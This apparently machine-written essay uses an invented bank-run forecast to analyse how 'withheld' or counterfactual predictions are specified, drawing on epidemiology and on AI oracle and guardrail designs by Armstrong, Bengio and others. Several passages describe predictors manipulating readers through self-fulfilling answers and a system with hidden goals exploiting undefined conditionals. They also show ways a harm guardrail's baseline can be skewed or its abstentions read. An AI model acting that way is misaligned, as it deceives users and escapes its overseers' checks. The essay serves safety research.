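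The supervisor could ask the AI system about three outcomes for the same bank. The first is the amount that depositors hold at the end of the month, to the nearest dollar. The second is whether there is a run within the month. The third is whether the bank made a loss last quarter, according to accounts that the auditor has signed but the bank has not yet published. Suppose the system puts the chance of a loss at 30%.

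| Outcome | After silent erasure | After announced silence | What the question must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits at the end of the month, to the dollar | One amount | Probably a different amount | What the page shows, its exact wording and when it appears |
| A run within the month | 2% | 8% | Whether the page is empty or shows something else, and roughly what |
| A loss in last quarter's signed accounts | 30% | 30% | Only that the withholding starts this month |

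For the accounts, "if the forecast were not delivered" is precise enough. The quarter is over, and nothing depositors see this month, including the forecast, can change what the auditor signed. The clause about delivery therefore doesn't affect the answer.

This depends on the accounts being final. If the managers were still preparing them, an alarming notice might lead them to set aside more money for bad loans, which could turn a small reported profit into a loss. It also depends on when the hypothetical history starts to differ from the actual one. If the programme had never existed, the bank might have had five years of different customers and inspections, and so different accounts last quarter.

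### Knowing which details matter

We know which details matter in these examples because we invented the figures. Researchers usually don't know, and this is the basis of the strongest objection to Hernán's rule, which Jan Vandenbroucke, Alex Broadbent and Neil Pearce raised in 2016 in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*. Suppose a researcher wants to study how running affects deaths related to obesity. To know whether "running" is well specified, they must know whether sprinting and middle-distance running have the same effect. To know whether "sprinting" is well specified, they must know whether sprinting 100 metres and sprinting 200 metres have the same effect. Each narrower description raises the same problem, so the researcher would have to answer infinitely many causal questions before asking the original one.

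The supervisor could face the same difficulty. Before asking about a notice, the supervisor would need to know whether its wording matters, then whether its signer matters, and then whether the hour it appears matters.

The objection defeats any demand for a perfect specification before research begins. Hernán and Robins don't demand that. They let researchers stop adding detail once experts agree that the remaining details, such as the direction in which people run round a park, have no effect on health. But that agreement is itself a belief about causes, so the rule requires some causal knowledge and can't be a neutral test that a question must pass before causal research starts.

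Deciding which details to specify is less circular than it may seem, because ruling out a detail usually takes less knowledge than measuring an effect. We can be confident that the colour of a surgeon's car doesn't affect an operation without knowing how many patients the operation saves. Researchers can also start with a rough description and divide it when they find that its versions have different effects, though an early estimate may turn out to have mixed several of those effects.

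Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce also point out that how an intervention is carried out sometimes hardly matters. High blood pressure can originate in the kidneys, the heart or the blood vessels, and the drugs that lower it work in several ways, but lowering it is generally beneficial whichever drug a patient takes. They conclude that precise specification wastes time in such cases. Hernán's rule also allows a researcher to leave the drug unspecified, provided there is evidence that the choice makes little difference.

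### What a strict rule would exclude

The pluralists Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce also fear that requiring specified interventions would narrow the science. Hernán had questioned the point of estimating an ill-defined effect, which scientists couldn't relate to a mechanism and policy makers couldn't turn into a measure. The pluralists answer with the history of research on smoking. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people might have an inborn tendency both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, in which case smoking itself might be harmless.

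Researchers rejected the genetic explanation largely because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades. A population's genes don't change that fast, so something new in the environment had to be responsible. Trends over time are weak evidence on their own, but these ruled out the main rival explanation. The argument did not require specifying how people would come to avoid smoking.

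Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce therefore recommend "pragmatic pluralism", in which epidemiologists use whichever concept of causation suits the problem. Asking "what intervention is this effect relative to?" may be revealing for one study and irrelevant or unhelpful for another.

Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith published a related criticism in the same year. According to Daniel and colleagues, Krieger and Davey Smith were alarmed by claims that race cannot be a cause because nobody can modify it, and argued that the effect of racism was what mattered for research on inequality.

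In their reply to both articles, Daniel and colleagues argue that interventions need to be feasible only when a study is meant to guide immediate policy, and write that "sufficient specificity is the ideal". They also distinguish the claim that an exposure causes a disease from the claim that it raises the risk by a stated amount, such as 20%. The second claim requires a much clearer description of the exposure. They think philosophers mostly discuss the first kind of claim, while epidemiologists usually need the second.

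That distinction fits the evidence on smoking. The trend in lung cancer helped to show that smoking was a cause, but it did not measure how much a particular change in smoking would achieve. The distinction also fits the bank example, where publishing the forecast raises the risk of a run compared with either silent erasure or announced silence, but a claim that it adds 8 points has to specify silent erasure as the comparison.

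Daniel and colleagues argue that "had they been Afro-Caribbean" leaves many questions unanswered, such as whether the people would have had different genes and which family would have brought them up, but that epidemiologists seldom need the answers. Researchers studying discrimination can ask what would happen if other people perceived someone's race differently, which is easier to specify. This approach works when the researcher cares about perception, but it helps little with questions about everything that follows from growing up as a member of a racial group.

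### Finding the intervention afterwards

Daniel and colleagues also offer a way to avoid the endless series of questions. A researcher can estimate an effect first and then ask which interventions it describes. It describes every "non-invasive" intervention, meaning one that would not change people's outcomes by imposing an exposure they already have.

One example is a study of infections caught in intensive care, which estimated how many patients would have died if nobody had caught an infection there. No hospital can prevent every infection, and a real preventive measure would probably have other effects too. The estimate describes the effect of the infections, so a hospital that introduces such a measure may see a different result.

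Suppose depositors saw an empty page in every past month when the supervisor withheld a forecast. Ordering staff to keep the page empty in those months would have changed nothing for depositors, so an estimate from the records applies to that order. It doesn't apply to an order to post a notice, which would have changed what depositors saw. The supervisor can reach this conclusion without settling the wording of any notice, but needs to know what the page showed in past months, just as researchers who study obesity need to know how people in their data became obese and where on the body they carry their fat.

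Greater precision also makes effects harder to estimate. Researchers can estimate the effect of a treatment only if people of every relevant kind received it, a condition called positivity. The more exactly they describe the treatment, the fewer people in the data received it. Daniel and colleagues quote advice to compromise, because neither "the right answer to entirely the wrong question" nor a wrong answer to the right question is useful.

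The earlier set of 1,000 invented records shows how much precision is lost by estimating each wording separately. It contains 700 announced silences, and a run occurred in about 8% of them. The standard error of that rate, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true chance, is about 1 percentage point. If the supervisor had used seven different wordings equally often, each would have only 100 cases and about eight runs, and the standard error would be about 2.7 points. An analyst couldn't reliably distinguish a wording that gives an 8% chance of a run from one that gives 10%. Unless the supervisor has reason to think the wordings have different effects, a single estimate for all seven would be more useful.

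### What applied researchers do

Eisenberg-Guyot and colleagues evaluate how applied epidemiologists treat the requirement, and other recent papers give examples of particular choices. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* argues that probably no exposure strictly satisfies consistency, since some variation can always be found. Different definitions of income can also involve different causes of ill health, so even unbiased studies of the same people should find different effects if they define income differently. The paper recommends that researchers state which kinds of exposure an estimate includes and how those kinds are likely to differ, instead of simply trying to minimise violations of consistency.

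*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* studies attendance at services, an exposure that covers different traditions, congregation sizes and styles of ritual. It acknowledges that averaging over them strains the consistency assumption and makes the result harder to interpret, even if the estimate is unbiased.

Other papers make the requirement depend on the question. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* applies it only to studies of what would happen if somebody changed the exposure, and requires only that variation in the exposure make no meaningful difference to its effect. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* notes that socioeconomic status, which combines many things, does not meet the requirement, but that inequality researchers often do not intend to intervene on it.

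An AI system that forecasts bank runs could follow the advice about income. If it can't tell how the user imagines the forecast being withheld, it could answer "2% if the page is empty, 8% if a notice appears". This is longer than a single figure, but it lets the user see that the probability depends on how the forecast is withheld.

### What the forecast is for

Dong proposes two tests for a well-defined intervention. The effect the researcher cares about must be well defined, and the intervention must be a good way to identify that effect. A researcher therefore has to start with the effect of interest, which for a forecast depends on what somebody wants to do with the answer. Dong doesn't discuss forecasts, but the proposal suggests how to choose between ways of withholding one.

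If the purpose is to inform officials who must decide whether to publish the forecast, they should specify what they would do instead of publishing it. If the law requires them to explain every missing forecast, they would post a notice, and the relevant chance of a run is 8%. If they would leave the page empty, the chance is 2%.

The officials' decision also determines how much vagueness they can tolerate. Publishing gives a 10% chance of a run. Suppose the officials will accept up to 5 extra points of risk because businesses find the forecasts useful. Publishing adds 8 points compared with an empty page, so they should withhold the forecast, but only 2 points compared with a notice, so they should publish. The vagueness of "withheld" matters here because it changes the decision. If they would accept only 1 extra point, they should withhold the forecast in both cases, and the 6-point gap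 between an empty page and a notice would not matter.

Real officials won't have these figures, but they can still ask whether the details left open could plausibly change their decision. In the experiment with photographs, a message about a withheld prediction changed people's accuracy by 3.5 points. That is a reason to specify at least whether readers see a message, but there is no comparable reason to specify the typeface.

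To judge the forecaster, staff must compare its answers with outcomes, so the version of non-delivery has to be one that occurs. It must also match the question the system answered. Suppose the supervisor asks for the chance of a run if the page is left empty, and the system correctly answers 2%. If staff check its answers against months in which the supervisor announced silence, when runs occur 8% of the time, the correct answer will look too low.

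A common way to score a forecast is by its squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Over many such months the average scores would be

forecast of 2%: 0.08 × (1 − 0.02)² + 0.92 × 0.02² ≈ 0.077

forecast of 8%: 0.08 × (1 − 0.08)² + 0.92 × 0.08² ≈ 0.074

A rival system that wrongly answered 8% to the question about an empty page would therefore get the better score. Developers who used these scores to choose between the systems would pick the one that had answered a different question.

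Judging a forecaster also requires some details that don't matter to depositors. Depositors are affected the same way whether staff erased a forecast at random or because they doubted it, as long as the page is empty and nobody does anything else about the bank. But if staff erase mainly the forecasts they doubt, the scores will measure the system's performance on those forecasts, not on all of them. The specification should therefore state how staff choose which forecasts to erase.

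If the supervisor only wants to know how well the system can assess a bank's finances, it is simpler to test the system against last quarter's signed accounts. Staff could score every answer, published or not, without specifying anything about the page. A good score would not be evidence that the system can predict how depositors react to a forecast or to its absence.

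## What proposed AI predictors mean by a withheld forecast

Designers of safer AI predictors usually ask what would happen without the forecast in order to remove any incentive for the system to choose answers for their influence on events. For this, they only need to ensure that the content of the answer doesn't affect the outcome the system predicts. A bank supervisor who asks how likely a run would be without the forecast wants to know the effect of publishing it. The supervisor also needs to know what depositors would see instead, because that affects the chance of a run.

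### Erasing answers at random

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle earns a reward only for answers that a random event erases. If the answer is not erased, the operators shut the oracle down before anyone reads the answer, so an answer that tricked its readers into setting the oracle free would earn nothing.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, shows that the design can work without a reward. A sequence predictor takes a history h of past observations and predictions and predicts the next observation, o. When an erasure occurs, the history also includes a message e. The system's task is always to predict o as if e had occurred. If an erased prediction never leaks out, then

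P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′) for any two predictions p and p′

After an erasure, what happens next doesn't depend on what the system predicted. Armstrong adds that such a prediction is easier to interpret than an ordinary one, because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it.

More than one kind of erasure satisfies this condition. If the supervisor posts the same notice after every erasure, the condition holds because the notice doesn't depend on the erased number, and the system should put the chance of a run at 8%. If the supervisor leaves the page empty, the condition also holds, but the system should put the chance at 2%. Both versions remove the reason to manipulate readers, and neither paper specifies whether readers find out about the erasure.

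One reply is that the operators' practice settles what a withheld forecast is. The system learns from rounds in which the forecast was really erased, so e stands for whatever happened in those rounds. This is a considerable advantage, since e then refers to something operators have actually done. Because the erasures are random, the erased rounds are also a fair sample of all rounds. But the system's answer is correct only while the operators keep to the same practice, and if they have sometimes posted a notice and sometimes left the page empty, the answer is an average over that mix.

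Real erasures also provide little data. A supervisor who asks about 1,000 banks a year and erases 1% of the answers gets about ten erasures a year. If each bank has a 2% chance of a run after an erasure, the supervisor will see about one such run every five years. The system would have to rely mostly on other evidence about how depositors behave.

Armstrong suggests estimating how manipulative a prediction might be by comparing what the same predictor predicts with and without e. For the supervisor's bank, the gap is 8 percentage points if erasures are silent (10% against 2%) and 2 points if the supervisor announces them. The same published forecast would look much more manipulative if erasures are silent, although depositors react to it in the same way in both cases.

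Armstrong's post also extends the idea to systems that act. The designers pick a route b by which an action must not influence the outcome, and a default action â. The system then scores each possible action a as if b took the values that it would take under the default:

Σ P(b | â, h) × E[S(o, a) | b, a, h]

where S is the score and the sum runs over the values of b. Any value of b that can occur under the default must also be possible under the other actions. To apply this to the bank, let b be whether depositors are calm or worried. In the earlier model of depositors, they are worried 5% of the time if the default is an empty page and 35% of the time if it is a notice. The formula works with either default, but the designers can't use it until they have chosen one.

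### A blank screen that no user ever sees

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle whose erasures are imaginary. The system learns a model of the real world, and its designers edit a copy of that model, called the planning world, so that people there always see a blank screen, whatever the oracle answers. The oracle chooses the answer that best predicts events in the planning world, and its real users always read that answer.

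This design specifies what readers see and doesn't require erasing any answers. Its weakness is that the system's records of the real world never include a blank screen. As a substitute, the paper suggests learning from earlier occasions when people received the answer to a different question. That answer told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would have.

The substitute works well for depositors, because this bank's page is empty both after a silent erasure and in a month when the supervisor publishes a forecast only for some other bank. It works less well for the person who typed the question. Someone who asks about a bank and gets a blank screen may suspect a fault or a refusal and look for the answer elsewhere, which nobody would do after receiving the answer they asked for.

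The word "always" also matters, because people may notice that the screen stays blank. The paper simplifies by considering only questions about the world two time steps ahead, which gives them little time to notice. If the question were about next year, people in the planning world would have a year to learn that the oracle never answers, and they might replace it.

### An output without influence

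In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper on Scientist AI, the user's question includes the assumption that the AI's output has no influence on reality. The paper describes this assumption in several ways, which correspond to different situations at the bank.

| Description of the assumption | Nearest equivalent at the bank | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| The output is "immediately deleted" | Silent erasure | 2% |
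| "A predefined mitigating action is taken" | An emergency loan, for example | Depends on the action |
| The AI "does not exist" | The programme never existed | 6% |
| The AI exists but does not affect the rest of the world | An empty page, or readers who are unmoved | 2%, if the earlier model of depositors is right |
| The AI is sandboxed or disconnected | An empty page or a notice, depending on what people are told | 2% or 8% |

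The first two descriptions come from a single sentence, although a mitigating action such as a loan could reduce the chance of a run to below 2%.

The paper's defence would be that users can choose among these examples. It requires only that the question be internally consistent, and any of the descriptions would stop the system from gaining by a self-fulfilling answer. That is a good reply to the concern about manipulation, but a user who asks only for the probability "if your output has no influence" has not chosen a description, so the answer could reasonably be 2% or 6%.

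The choice also affects safety, because of a problem that the paper itself raises. The probability of a run given that staff delete the answer is

P(run | deleted) = P(run and deleted) / P(deleted)

If the training data rule out deletion, both numbers on the right are zero and the ratio is undefined. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective equally well, and a system with hidden goals could pick whichever number served them. The paper proposes that a guardrail, a check on outputs before release, should reject questions whose premise is impossible or extremely improbable.

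"Staff delete this answer" should pass because it is an ordinary event, but "the AI does not exist" may fail if the data contain records of the AI. So the proposal works best with forms of withholding that people sometimes carry out. The paper cites *Conditioning Predictive Models* for the idea of counterfactual questions, but that work is "generally pessimistic" about asking a model to assume that people ignore its output.

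The 2025 paper also suggests asking another copy of the system whether revealing the answer might do harm, and withholding the answer if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. This test doesn't require specifying what would happen if the system withheld its answer. With a threshold of 5%, it would block the bank forecast because a run has a 10% chance after publication. It would also block the forecast for a bank whose chance of a run is 30% whether or not the supervisor publishes anything, even though publishing adds no risk.

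### Abstention as a baseline

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues avoids this by comparing release with abstention, in which the system returns the symbol "noprediction". The paper uses the do-operator to treat the system's output as set by an intervention. Setting an output in a causal model makes sense even if the output would never have occurred naturally, so this avoids dividing by zero. The predictor still has to learn the intervention's effects, and Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, deliberately created cases of self-affecting predictions to its training data. They also require that an intervention on the output change only the predictor's estimates about the future. For the bank, the 30% chance that last quarter's signed accounts show a loss would stay the same whatever the system released.

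The paper requires that any number the system releases still be its prediction once it accounts for the effect of releasing that number. Several numbers may meet this condition, or none may. In either case, explicit rules that people can audit determine what the system releases.

In this design, the forecast describes the world in which people read it, and the world without it is mainly a baseline for measuring harm. That partly answers an objection by Heitzig, who argues that a question beginning "assuming I never learn this answer" has a false premise once the asker reads the answer, so the answer "describes the wrong world". Heitzig is right about a depositor deciding what to do after reading the forecast, but an official deciding whether to release it needs to know about both worlds.

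The baseline enters through a measure called log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. Let H be a harmful event that the designers specify, c the context of the question, and q the probability that the system would release. The risk that release adds is

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(output = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(output = noprediction))

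where Q stands for the predictor's own estimates. The system's answers to all other questions follow the same rule in both terms. The guardrail releases q if Δ is below a threshold α, and otherwise returns "noprediction".

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. That turns a 2% chance into 5.3% and a 40% chance into 64%, so the same threshold allows a much larger increase in percentage points when the event is already fairly likely.

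### The bank forecast at a threshold of 1

Bengio and colleagues' rule can be applied to the invented bank-run figures, though they do not discuss bank runs. Let H be a run on the bank and α be 1. The chance of a run after publication is 10%, or −2.20 in log-odds.

| What happens if the system abstains | Chance of a run | Log-odds | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page is empty | 2% | −3.89 | 1.69 | Withhold |
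| An old figure stays on display | 3% | −3.48 | 1.28 | Withhold |
| A notice announces that no forecast will appear | 8% | −2.44 | 0.25 | Release |

The guardrail withholds the forecast if the chance of a run after an abstention is below about 3.9%, and releases it if the chance is higher. The forecast, the bank and the threshold are the same in every row.

The right baseline is whatever the system and the supervisor would actually do if the guardrail withheld the forecast, because that is the alternative to releasing it. With another baseline, the guardrail can increase the risk of a run. Suppose publication were less alarming and gave a 6% chance of a run. Measured against an empty page, Δ would be 1.14, so the guardrail would withhold the forecast. If the website then displayed a notice, the chance of a run would be 8%, which is 2 percentage points higher than if the forecast had been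 published.

The opposite mistake can occur when the guardrail's risk estimate is based on a notice being posted but the page would stay empty. The guardrail then releases the 10% forecast because it appears to add little risk, although withholding it would have reduced the chance of a run to 2%.

When the baseline is the real alternative, a notice that alarms depositors more makes Δ smaller, so the guardrail releases more forecasts. A supervisor who wanted to publish more could do so by wording the notice badly. The supervisor should therefore first choose the least harmful available way of withholding forecasts, and then set the guardrail to compare release with that.

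Bengio and colleagues could answer that their baseline is not vague, because the intervention sets the output to "noprediction" and the predictor's causal model computes the rest, including how the website handles that symbol. As with Pearl's treatment of a state, this yields a single number only for a particular website, so the predictor needs information about how the website works. The context c contains the question's own context and may include the history of earlier questions, but the definition doesn't require a description of what readers see after an abstention. A predictor that assigned equal probability to an empty page and a notice would put the chance of a run after an abstention at 5%. Δ would then be 0.75, and the guardrail would release the forecast even if the page was going to be empty.

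A guardrail could also use the whole range of Δ. Heitzig suggests that a system that estimates harm as a set of probabilities could choose between releasing, abstaining and deferring to a person. Here the uncertainty is about the baseline, and Δ lies between 0.25 and 1.69. That range includes the threshold of 1, so the system could ask the supervisor what the page will show before it decides.

### What an abstention gives away

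LawZero, an organisation to which Bengio and several co-authors belong, illustrates the guardrail with an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. LawZero calls that risk "clearly much too high", so the system returns "noprediction".

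The example gives no figure for the baseline, although the rule requires one. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. But the guardrail would have no obvious reason to withhold an answer about a procedure that was certain to fail, so a user who knows how it works could take an abstention as a sign that the procedure is promising. If this raised the chance of harm after an abstention to 15%, Δ would be 0.89, which is below the threshold, and the guardrail would release the answer.

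Depositors can draw the same inference. If a guardrail withholds only alarming forecasts, people who know the rule can tell from any abstention that the forecast was alarming. A good predictor would account for this when it estimated the chance of harm after "noprediction", as Bengio and colleagues could reply, but that would make the estimated baseline more accurate without making the abstention any safer. Refusing all questions on a dangerous subject would reveal less, since the refusal would be the same whether or not the procedure worked.

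A notice that alarms depositors also breaks the earlier assumption that abstaining leads to inaction. The formula still correctly measures the effect of release relative to the notice, but the guardrail now permits riskier forecasts. At a threshold of α = 1, it would release a forecast that brought the chance of a run to 19%, compared with at most 5.3% if the alternative were an empty page. Even with α close to zero, it would release any forecast that kept the chance of a run below 8%, four times the chance in an ordinary month.

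For systems that take actions, the paper calls for a conservative default action and also allows "noprediction" to trigger a safe fallback policy. For the bank, the fallback could be an instruction to leave the page empty. A stronger fallback, such as an emergency loan, would lower the baseline further, so the guardrail would withhold more forecasts.

### Abstaining once and abstaining always

The guardrail compares releasing one forecast with abstaining once, but the baseline for a whole deployment is a system that abstains on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if the log-odds of harm under the guarded system exceed those under constant abstention by more than a limit, A_safe. This comparison uses the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the training data, whereas the guardrail has to rely on the predictor's own estimates.

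Abstaining once and abstaining always are different treatments for the depositors. A "noprediction" for this bank stands out when the system answers questions about most banks, but depositors learn nothing about any particular bank from the symbol when the system never answers. Suppose constant abstention has the same effect on depositors as if the programme had never existed, with a 6% chance of a run.

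| Comparison for this bank | Chance of a run without its forecast | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| The system abstains only on this bank | 8% | 0.25 |
| The system abstains on every bank | 6% | 0.55 |

The larger figure includes an effect that the comparison for one bank leaves out. When the system publishes forecasts for other banks, its silence about this one becomes more alarming. Releasing each forecast can therefore look harmless compared with withholding only that one, while the programme as a whole adds more risk than those comparisons suggest.

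Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose the harmful event has a 0.1% chance under constant abstention, and each of 50 releases adds 0.1 to its log-odds. Each release is well below a threshold of 1, but if the increases simply add up, the total is 5 and the chance of harm rises to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could combine in this way, and say that a real deployment must establish how the individual changes relate to the total. If they do add up, designers can set a limit on the total and divide it among the releases. With A_safe equal to 2 and divided equally among 50 releases, each could add at most 0.04. The bank forecast would then fail even when compared with a notice, since it adds 0.25.

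The paper's guarantee covers a single predictor, and the paper leaves deployments with several predictors to future work. The bank example shows why these are difficult. Suppose each of the three forecasters described earlier has its own guardrail. One forecast affects depositors as much as three, so each guardrail calculates that its forecaster adds nothing to the chance of a run by publishing if the other two publish. All three publish, and together they raise the chance of a run from 2% to 10%.

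Each guardrail has used the right baseline for its own decision. To detect the 8 points that the forecasters jointly add, the guardrails would have to compare releasing all the forecasts with withholding all of them.
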